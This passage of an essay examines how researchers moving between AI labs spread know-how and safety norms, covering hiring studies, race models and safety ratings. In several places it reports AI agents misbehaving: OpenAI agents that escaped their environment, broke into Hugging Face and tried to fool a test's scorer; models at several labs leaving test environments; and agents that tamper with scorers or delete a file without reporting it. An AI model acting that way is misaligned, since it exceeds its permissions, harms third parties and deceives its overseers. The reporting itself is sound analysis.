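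Companies that hired from more AI-intensive firms had slightly higher sales. Wang and colleagues put the effect at around 0.5%, which in their logarithmic model means that a company had about 0.35% higher sales if the firms it hired from were twice as AI-intensive. They point out that AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce, a tenth of the share of IT workers in earlier studies. Relative to these workforce shares, the spillover was two to three times as large as for traditional IT.

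Wang and colleagues also report that the gains came only from source firms that experimented a lot or had flat hierarchies, and that flatness mattered more when they tested both together. They argue that such firms train generalists, who are more useful elsewhere. But there is reason to doubt their measure of flatness, which divides the number of employees by the number of seniority levels. Because there can be at most twelve levels, large companies tend to score as flatter. A company with 120,000 employees on twelve levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 people on four levels scores 15. The result may therefore partly mean that workers from large companies bring more with them, which is close to the opposite of the paper's explanation.

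It is also uncertain whether hiring caused the gains, because better-run companies may both sell more and attract people from AI-intensive firms. To address this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete clauses, which affect hiring but shouldn't otherwise affect a company's sales. The estimated effect kept its sign but grew so much that they chose not to interpret its size. The study is also about ordinary companies. It measured gains only at publicly listed firms, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the AI workers in it had never worked on a frontier model.

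Together, the studies make it very plausible that people take knowledge with them when they change firms, and that the amount varies a lot with the receiving firm. None comes close to estimating how much someone who helped train the world's best model would take.

### Other ways to catch up

A lab that can't hire the right people has alternatives.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What it still lacks |
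| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Judgement, unpublished results, a sense of direction | Computing power, money, the rest of the team |
| Papers | Methods that the leading lab chose to publish | The details that the lab left out |
| Open models | A finished model that it can run and adapt | The ability to build the next one |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Some of the behaviour of the rival's model | A strong model of its own to start from |
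| Theft of a model | The model itself, possibly before its release | The ability to build the next one |
| Theft of documents or code | Written secrets | The judgement to use them well |

Training a model on a rival's outputs, which engineers call distillation, is cheap. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 to make Alpaca, a small chatbot trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. But *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that such imitations picked up the better model's style but little of its ability, except on tasks that the examples covered well. The method works better with more examples and a stronger starting model, and labs now take it seriously. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

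Theft can transfer more capability in a day than a hire can in a year, because a model is a file. Whoever copies it gets all of the model's capabilities but does not learn how to make a better one. Theft and hiring can also overlap. In 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was working with Chinese technology companies.

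Unlike most of these routes, hiring helps with the next model as well as the current one. Distillation and open models mainly help a lab follow others, because someone else has to build the better model first. A lab that wants to lead needs people who can decide what to try when there is nothing to copy.

The time a hire saves depends on how long the old lab's secrets would have lasted without the hire. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and published much of its recipe. Meta took two years to release a model similar in size and performance to GPT-3, even though GPT-3's recipe had been largely public since May 2020. DeepSeek was faster because by 2024 it had the chips, the team and the conviction that the work was worth doing,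 and OpenAI had shown with o1 that such a model was possible. In 2020 most companies lacked that conviction, and without it the recipe was of little use.

The research group Epoch AI gave a broader estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), which put the best open models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones. That gap reflects differences in money and computing power as well as secrets, so it only loosely indicates how long secrets alone can keep a lab ahead.

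Improvements in method can also be converted into computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. On that estimate, a lab whose methods are eight months out of date has to spend about $2 billion on a training run that would cost the leader $1 billion. A group of hires who together closed the gap would save it $1 billion on the first run. No single researcher knows all of it, but the sums make it easier to understand why Meta reportedly offered some researchers between $200 million and $500 million in 2025. (Wang and colleagues mention these offers, and add that Meta cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division that October. Even at that price, hiring is no guarantee.)

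A few good hires probably save a rich lab months rather than years if it already knows roughly what it is doing. They could save it much more time if it is heading in the wrong direction and its leaders listen to them.

### When AI systems do much of the research

All this evidence comes from a time when people did the research. *When AI Builds Itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures lines of code, not their quality.

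Estimates of the real gain vary. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's own researchers estimated an average gain of a factor of four from the model Mythos. He doubts that figure, partly because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, and he cites an estimate of 1.6 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, derived a factor of more than two from the eightfold increase in code, assuming the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

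METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

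Human know-how may be losing its value. Coding agents can find many of the faults that once took an experienced researcher to spot, and labs that start late can rent these agents too. A lab that can run hundreds of automated experiments has less need of someone who remembers which ideas failed. A growing share of a lab's experience may also end up in its models and in the instructions it writes for its agents, which employees can't take to their next job. A departing researcher's knowledge also goes out of date sooner as research speeds up. If the pace doubles, knowledge becomes as outdated in six months as it used to in a year.

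But at twice the pace, a six-month lead also contains as much progress as a year-long lead did before, so someone who moves straight from the leader to a laggard has more to tell on the first day than she would have had in 2024. And most of the work that AI has taken over so far isn't what makes a senior researcher valuable. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR understood AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might. Until it can, people still choose the direction of the work, and each of them has much more AI labour to direct.

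Small teams could gain the most from AI that multiplies researchers' work. If it multiplies the work of Discovery Loop's 43 people by between 1.6 and 4, they can do as much as about 70 to 170 people could without it. Larger rivals get the same multiplier, so Discovery Loop doesn't catch up in relative terms. But if a frontier model takes a minimum amount of skilled work, the multiplier can bring a small team above that minimum. More spin-outs would then be able to build dangerous systems, even if none of them ever took the lead.

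Founders do lose access to the best tools when they leave. A lab can use its strongest model for its own research months before outsiders can rent it, and the lab has more chips to run it on. The longer labs hold back their models, the greater this disadvantage is for a spin-out.

Anthropic evidently thinks some human knowledge is still worth protecting. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Protecting secrets is also a convenient reason to withhold embarrassing facts, and outsiders can't check. But if Anthropic is sincere, a few pages about where progress is coming from would help a rival even now, and many of its researchers presumably know what is on them.

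For the next year or so, the case that a few well-equipped researchers who change labs will achieve more looks stronger, because it requires only tools that already exist. If AI systems also take over choosing research directions, most of the know-how will be in the models. A stolen model would then spread far more capability than a resignation, because it could also do the researcher's work.

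## Do more labs and smaller leads make a race more dangerous?

In the simplest mathematical model of an AI race, disaster becomes more likely as the number of competitors grows and as the lead shrinks. In a later model, however, a desperate competitor that is slightly behind may become more careful once it catches up. Both models leave out the main argument for having several labs, which is that no single lab holds all the power. In 2026, lab leaders described their situation much as the models do, but they also took a few actions that the models don't allow for.

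### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner avoids disaster with probability equal to its chosen s.

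Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety level. To win instead, the follower has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. Its own safety level has to be just under s − Δ, which is also roughly the payoff it can expect. So the follower gains by undercutting the leader only if

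s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader sets its level of precaution at Δ/e, or at 1 if the ratio is higher than 1. Taking more precautions would encourage the follower to take fewer and try to overtake it, while taking fewer would add risk without any benefit to the leader.

With e = 1, a lead of 0.4 gives a 60% chance of disaster. If some of the leader's best people join the runner-up and the lead falls to 0.2, the chance rises to 80%. With e = 0.5, the same drop raises it from 20% to 60%. The leader always wins, so the runner-up adds to the risk only by being close enough to threaten it. A third team that trails both has no effect, which suggests that most small new labs don't add to this risk until they get near second place.

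To study the effect of the number of teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. If µ is 1, the capabilities of n teams divide the range into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the average lead is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, the average chance of disaster is then 1 − 1/(n + 1), or 67% for two teams and 83% for five. The paper's general formula gives the same figures.

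The paper also has formulas for teams that know less. With µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

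The race is safest when teams don't know their own capabilities, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to take risks. Hiding teams' capabilities from their rivals helps only in some cases. In the table, openness is safer than secrecy at the lower level of enmity, but secrecy becomes safer if µ is high, meaning that capability counts for much more than corner-cutting.

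A high µ also produces the one case in which extra teams reduce the risk. If µ is 5, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

These percentages are not forecasts. Setting µ to 1 means that a team can gain an advantage as large as the gap between the best possible team and the worst by dropping all its precautions, which is an extreme assumption. When µ is 5, with full enmity and open information, the risk is 19% for two teams and 39% for five.

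The comparisons between these risks are more useful than their absolute levels, because researchers who change labs can affect every quantity in the model. If know-how spreads until all the teams are about equally good, µ falls. With two bitter rivals, halving µ raises the risk from 67% to 83%, exactly as much as adding three teams does. Ordinary hiring could therefore make a race as dangerous as a wave of spin-outs would. But if movers build trust between labs, e falls, and five teams with half the enmity are about as safe as two with full enmity. Founders who left after a quarrel may instead raise e. Movers also bring news of their old lab's progress, which shifts labs towards the bottom row of the table.

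The effect of a researcher's move on the lead can reverse over time. While Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, every engineer who left OpenAI for Anthropic helped close the gap. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes Anthropic as winning the race by September 2026. If he is right, the same moves now lengthen Anthropic's lead, which in this model makes everyone safer.

### When it is safer to help a lab that is behind

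*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that want to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon, to gain a decisive advantage. In each of many rounds, a state may learn more about the technology, and it chooses whether to deploy what it has or wait. A state that knows more can get the same performance with less danger, and one that has mastered the technology can use it safely. Unlike in Armstrong's model, the state that is behind can win the race or cause a disaster.

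Some invented numbers illustrate the laggard's choice. Suppose a disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e. The laggard has a crude version of the technology, and using it brings a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster. For simplicity, assume the laggard is sure to lose if it waits.

- With e = 0.8, waiting costs it 0.8. Deploying costs 0.1 for the possible disaster plus 0.7 × 0.8 for the chance that it loses anyway, or 0.66 in total, so it gambles.
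- With e = 0.3, waiting costs 0.3 and deploying costs 0.31, so it waits.
- With e = 0.8 but only a 1% chance of winning, waiting costs 0.8 and deploying costs about 0.81, so it waits again.

If the laggard in the first example catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, with perhaps a 1% chance of disaster instead of 10%, and the shared risk falls. In the other two examples, the laggard was doing nothing dangerous. Catching up would give it a reason to deploy, so the shared risk would rise.

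If this holds for AI labs, the most harmful hire would be one that lifts a hopeless lab to the point where it can win, but only by cutting corners. A later hire that brings the same lab level with the leader might reduce the risk. Nobody can measure a lab's position precisely enough to base a hiring policy on this, and Stafford and colleagues warn against reading the result too generally. They think reducing enmity may do more good than adjusting the gap, and in their model more enmity never makes a race safer. They also extended the model to three states and found the same exception. Still, they suspect extra competitors usually add to the danger, because each has less hope of being first to a version that is both safe and effective.

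They also found that safety improvements can increase risk. Suppose a lab holds back a model because it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A newly hired safety specialist cuts that to 8%, and the managers decide that 8% is acceptable. The risk from that model rises from zero to 8%, even though the specialist did her job well. Her work would have been much more clearly beneficial if she had cut the risk to 0.1%, or if the managers had intended to release the model anyway.

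There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending in each round.

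The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later, exploratory analyses, an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, as expected from both models, but the estimated effect of a lead was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment doesn't show whether people take more care when the disaster would hit everyone.

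### More labs, more chances to misjudge

More labs might mean more danger even without competition. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group can do too many harmful things even if every member wants only the common good.

Suppose several labs are each able to publish a model that would do more harm than good. Every lab honestly estimates the value of publication, and some estimates are too high. Any lab whose estimate comes out positive publishes, and the others can't undo it. If each lab has a probability p of making this mistake, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N labs makes it is

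1 − (1 − p)^N.

In one of the paper's examples, the harm is as large as a typical error in estimating it, so p, the chance that any one actor goes ahead, is about 16%. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. With twelve, the same formula gives 87%. The risk can therefore be high even if the average lab is quite sensible, because the most optimistic lab can go ahead on its own and everybody bears the harm.

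The labs' errors, like their accidents, are probably not independent. A dozen labs run by people who learned their trade at Google and OpenAI may behave like four or five independent ones. This makes it less likely that at least one lab will misjudge any given decision, but when one does, more of the others will make the same mistake.

The people who start new labs are also self-selected, so their effect on risk depends on why they left their old employer. If they found it too cautious, their new labs will add the optimists whose judgement causes the problem. Founders who left because their employer wasn't cautious enough would have held back anyway, so adding them does less harm in this way.

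The same arithmetic makes a joint slowdown less likely as the number of labs grows, if the slowdown needs every lab to take part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse applies in reverse when any one member of a group can spoil a plan that needs everyone. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to slow down, the chance that all agree is 66% with four labs and only 28% with twelve.

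Bostrom and colleagues propose that each actor hold back unless its estimate of an action's value is well above zero, with a wider margin the more actors there are. In their worked example, where the errors in the estimates vary about as much as the true values, four actors should wait for an estimate nearly twice as high as two actors should. A lab that cares mainly about its revenue has no reason to follow this rule. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* challenges the rule itself, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity. People who ignored the majority have done a great deal of good, and others could usually correct their mistakes. The case for deferring to other labs is much stronger for actions that nobody could reverse, such as releasing the files of a dangerous model.

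### What several labs are good for

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that Rose Hadshar co-wrote, tentatively rejects merging Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some people have proposed such a merger. If fewer labs are safer, a single one should be safest.

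According to the note, a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps by less than it seems. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain companies that stay separate. Competition can also improve safety when labs test each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or sell to customers who can recognise a safer product.

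The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project could pool its computing power and gain a longer lead, which could let it be more cautious later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and it might be hard to slow down a project at the crucial moment if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China. The effect on theft is also uncertain, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend but would attract more determined attackers.

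Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with similar systems, and no commercial need to sell its best ones. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training an AI system to be loyal to a few people. A small group could then use the project to take control of a country. A permanent dictatorship is on the same scale as the other catastrophes in this debate, so a merger that prevented accidents but made a coup more likely could increase total risk. Forethought admits that checks and balances might reduce the danger, but doubts that they would survive once the project had enormous power.

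In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski compares AI to medicine and aviation, which became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He also expects researchers with fewer resources to try safety techniques that the big labs overlook. The argument supports his proposed publicly accessible research commons more than it supports adding another secretive company. It also applies only to mistakes that people survive and can correct.

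Labs drew attention to each other's errors in 2026. That summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used the incident as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, and said that similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. A chief executive has an obvious interest in talking about a competitor's accident. This is useful to the public, and a single project would have no competitor to do it.

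Most of this benefit comes from the first few labs. Going from one lab to three creates competitors that can expose each other, while going from ten to twelve probably adds little. The danger in Armstrong's model also grows most with the first few teams. With full enmity and open information, a lone team has no reason to take any risk, but the danger reaches 67% with two teams, 83% with five and 92% with twelve. The debate about a single project is therefore a poor guide to the value of one more spin-out, which changes both the benefit and the danger rather little unless it gets close to the lead.

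### What lab leaders and staff said in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. It described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of SSI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if neither does.

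In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI was steering its research towards AI that improves itself because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He added that he wasn't implying that a great acceleration was the right collective choice. He also judged that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His account is close to what we would expect from someone inside a lab following the leader's rule in Armstrong's model, where the lab takes fewer precautions than it would like because of what its rivals would do otherwise.

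Some of the labs' behaviour fits the models less well. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident without waiting for its rivals. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators whether or not other labs did, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he writes that the company has several times given up "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Armstrong's model predicts that a leader will give up some of its lead to take precautions, but not that a follower will pause, as OpenAI did. However, OpenAI's pause was only partial, and it released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, soon afterwards.

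Labs can also talk to each other, which the teams in the models can't. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four largest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. In an essay that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic had already said that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements of this kind as a way out of the race. A lab that makes a conditional promise loses nothing if its rivals refuse, but somebody has to check that the rivals comply.

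There are reasons to discount what the leaders say. Karpf objects that the company calling for restraint is also in the lead, and asks why the industry should police itself. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position suits the leader best. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. But the employees' statement is harder to dismiss, because many of its signatories don't set company policy and asked for limits on their own work.

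Three assumptions of the models look doubtful in the light of all this.

Armstrong's model treats every precaution as a loss of speed. Pachocki says OpenAI's concrete advances in alignment and monitoring have been closely tied to general progress, and he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold progress back. If so, a lab that neglects safety may eventually become slower. Amodei goes further and argues for a "race to the top", in which good practice helps a lab win. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Here competition for researchers spreads good practice, an effect Armstrong's model leaves out. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates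 the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety practices, and that the safety practices are still far from adequate.

Both models also assume that the race has a permanent winner. So far, labs that fell behind have been able to recover, which makes second place less frightening. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. AI that improves itself could create that kind of race, because a lab a few months ahead might then pull away for good. Lab leaders became more worried about racing at about the time they began to expect this.

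The third doubtful assumption is that every competitor feels the same enmity. Someone at OpenAI who takes extinction seriously can hardly think a safe win for Anthropic would be as bad as extinction, so e between American labs should be low, though people may act as if it were higher when their money and status depend on winning. Governments talk differently about each other. Taken literally, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's comments in September imply an e close to 1. He said, Axios reports, that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters".

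So when a researcher moves from one American lab to another, the gap narrows between competitors who could probably accept losing and who have some chance of agreeing to slow down. A move from an American lab to a Chinese one affects a race in which both governments may be much more willing to take risks. Armstrong's model implies that this second move is more dangerous if it shortens the lead. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, it could even reduce the risk if the Chinese lab was already close enough to take desperate risks, but there is no good evidence on whether any Chinese lab is that close.

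## Do safety norms and safety know-how move with people?

A new hire can make a lab more cautious as well as more capable. Someone who has tested dangerous models at one lab knows where to look for faults at the next. If her old lab delayed releases when tests went badly, she will expect her new one to do the same, and if she is senior or hard to replace, she can insist on it. If enough people like her change jobs, the habits of the most careful labs spread to the rest, which may make the race safer even as the leading lab's advantage shrinks.

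To bring safety norms and know-how into a new lab, a researcher needs authority, or at least influence with someone who can delay a release. She needs a budget, because safety tests use the same chips as the lab's other work. She also needs colleagues who share her view of what is normal, or her objections will look like a personal preference.

Safety researchers' skill does little to reduce risk at a lab where they lack the authority to get faults fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's testers find 30% of the dangerous faults in its models and its managers fix half of those. The lab then fixes 15% of its dangerous faults, and a new hire who doubles the testers' success rate raises that to 30%. At a lab whose managers fix only one reported fault in ten, the same hire raises the share from 3% to 6%. That lab would do better to keep its old testers and fix half of the faults they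 report, which would raise the share to 15%.

*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola et al., 2018) tested how large a minority must be to change a group's convention. Small groups of strangers settled on a name for a face in a photograph, and the researchers then added people who persistently used a different name. The newcomers usually failed to change the group's choice when they made up less than about a quarter of it, and usually succeeded above that. A quarter is probably too low for a lab, where changing a habit can mean losing a product launch. But the result suggests that one cautious hire will not change a company of several thousand people, though two might change a team of eight. Founders are the whole company at first, so if norms move with people at all, they should move into spin-outs.

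### Safety ratings and the origins of founders

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough test. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, including testing and the treatment of whistleblowers and the public. The July 2026 scores use a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Lab | Grade | Score | Where its founders came from |
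| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Google, universities and technology companies |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | No earlier frontier lab |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | No earlier frontier lab |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | A Chinese university |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No earlier frontier lab |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others |
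| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | A hedge fund |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | DeepMind and Meta |

Four of these labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral) had founders from other leading AI labs. They average 1.48, compared with 1.11 for the other five, which seems to mildly support the hopeful argument but depends on counting OpenAI as a spin-out. That classification is doubtful, since most of OpenAI's founders came from elsewhere and there was hardly a frontier when it started in 2015. Moving OpenAI to the other group changes the averages to 1.21 for the spin-outs and 1.31 for the others, so the comparison can't settle much.

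The grades fit the founders' reasons for starting a lab better than they fit where the founders came from. Anthropic and OpenAI both put safety first when they launched, and they hold the top two places. If the panel had ranked the nine labs at random, a given pair would come out on top once in 36 times. That is suggestive, but patterns like this are easy to find after seeing the results. It is also unclear whether the founders brought their norms from their old labs or formed them in reaction to those labs. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly because they wanted to do things differently.

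xAI is the hard case for anyone who expects caution to spread by itself. Its founding team had worked at several of the labs with the most developed safety work, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, advised it from the start. It still got an F. One likely explanation is that most of the team had built models at their old labs rather than tested them for danger, so they had capability to bring and not much safety know-how. Another is that Elon Musk controlled the company, so his priorities counted for more than theirs.

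xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and from a D to an F, between the winter 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index. Perhaps the company lost some of its caution when the last of Musk's co-founders left, but the merger with SpaceX complicates this comparison too, and a D was already a poor grade.

(The index is also an imperfect measure of caution. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how much a company shares with the public, so a lab that took great care in private would still lose marks.)

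Testing the models themselves avoids that problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios, repeats every variant five times, and looks for shortcuts such as tampering with the program that scores the work. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

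OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. This roughly matches the three companies' order in the index, except that OpenAI did better than Anthropic here.

The differences between companies are hard to credit to founders or company culture, because models from the same company also differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between Claude and Grok. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more than three times as often as Anthropic's newer models. Much of what Gray Swan measured must therefore depend on how a company trained a particular model. OpenAI also had an urgent reason to work on reducing cheating after July 2026, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to fool the scorer of a security test. Its good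 result in December may owe more to that incident than to the people it hired.

The margins of error are wide too. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but sells private ones to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

### How safety frameworks spread

Documents are easier to trace than habits. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those precautions in place in time.

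People who had left OpenAI did much of this work. They included all of Anthropic's founders and Beth Barnes, who ran ARC Evals, the evaluation group (later METR) that advised Anthropic on the policy. Between them they wrote down a norm that OpenAI didn't yet have. It is less clear whether they needed to leave to do this, because ARC Evals published the general idea for any lab to use, and someone inside OpenAI might have taken it up.

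Other labs then adopted the idea without hiring the people behind it. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No known author of Anthropic's policy had moved to either company. Most staff who moved between OpenAI and Anthropic went from OpenAI to Anthropic, the opposite direction to the idea. Both companies could read what Anthropic had written. The British government had also asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

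Government pressure mattered more as frameworks spread further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own, including xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave xAI a D for its safety framework, Z.ai a D- and Mistral an F. Signing the promise evidently didn't give companies the will, or perhaps the staff, to carry it out.

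The panel's grades are also weak evidence that testing skill is harder to copy than a document. A company can quickly copy the list of dangerous capabilities from a rival's framework, but testing for them takes tacit skill that is slower to acquire. Of the six lowest-scoring labs, four got a slightly worse grade for assessing risks than for their frameworks, and the other two failed both. However, the panel may just grade testing more strictly.

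By 2025 some of these safety norms were law. GovAI notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act built on the labs' frameworks. A law can apply to companies that no cautious researcher would want to join, and it remains in force after the people who first argued for it have left.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than a law but asks for more than a document. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of protection:

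- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

This arrangement doesn't depend on where a company's staff used to work, and it looks more like a financial audit than something a researcher would carry from one lab to another. Accidents partly prompted it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models got out of their test environments.

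The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties, but it has led the six companies to set deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

Those auditors will need to know how to test a frontier model, and most people who know how learned it at a frontier lab. An auditor with the right checklist but no such experience would be much like the laser builders who tried to learn from someone who had never built a laser. So moves may matter more once rules exist, because the rules create jobs that give former lab employees authority.

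### How long a norm lasts

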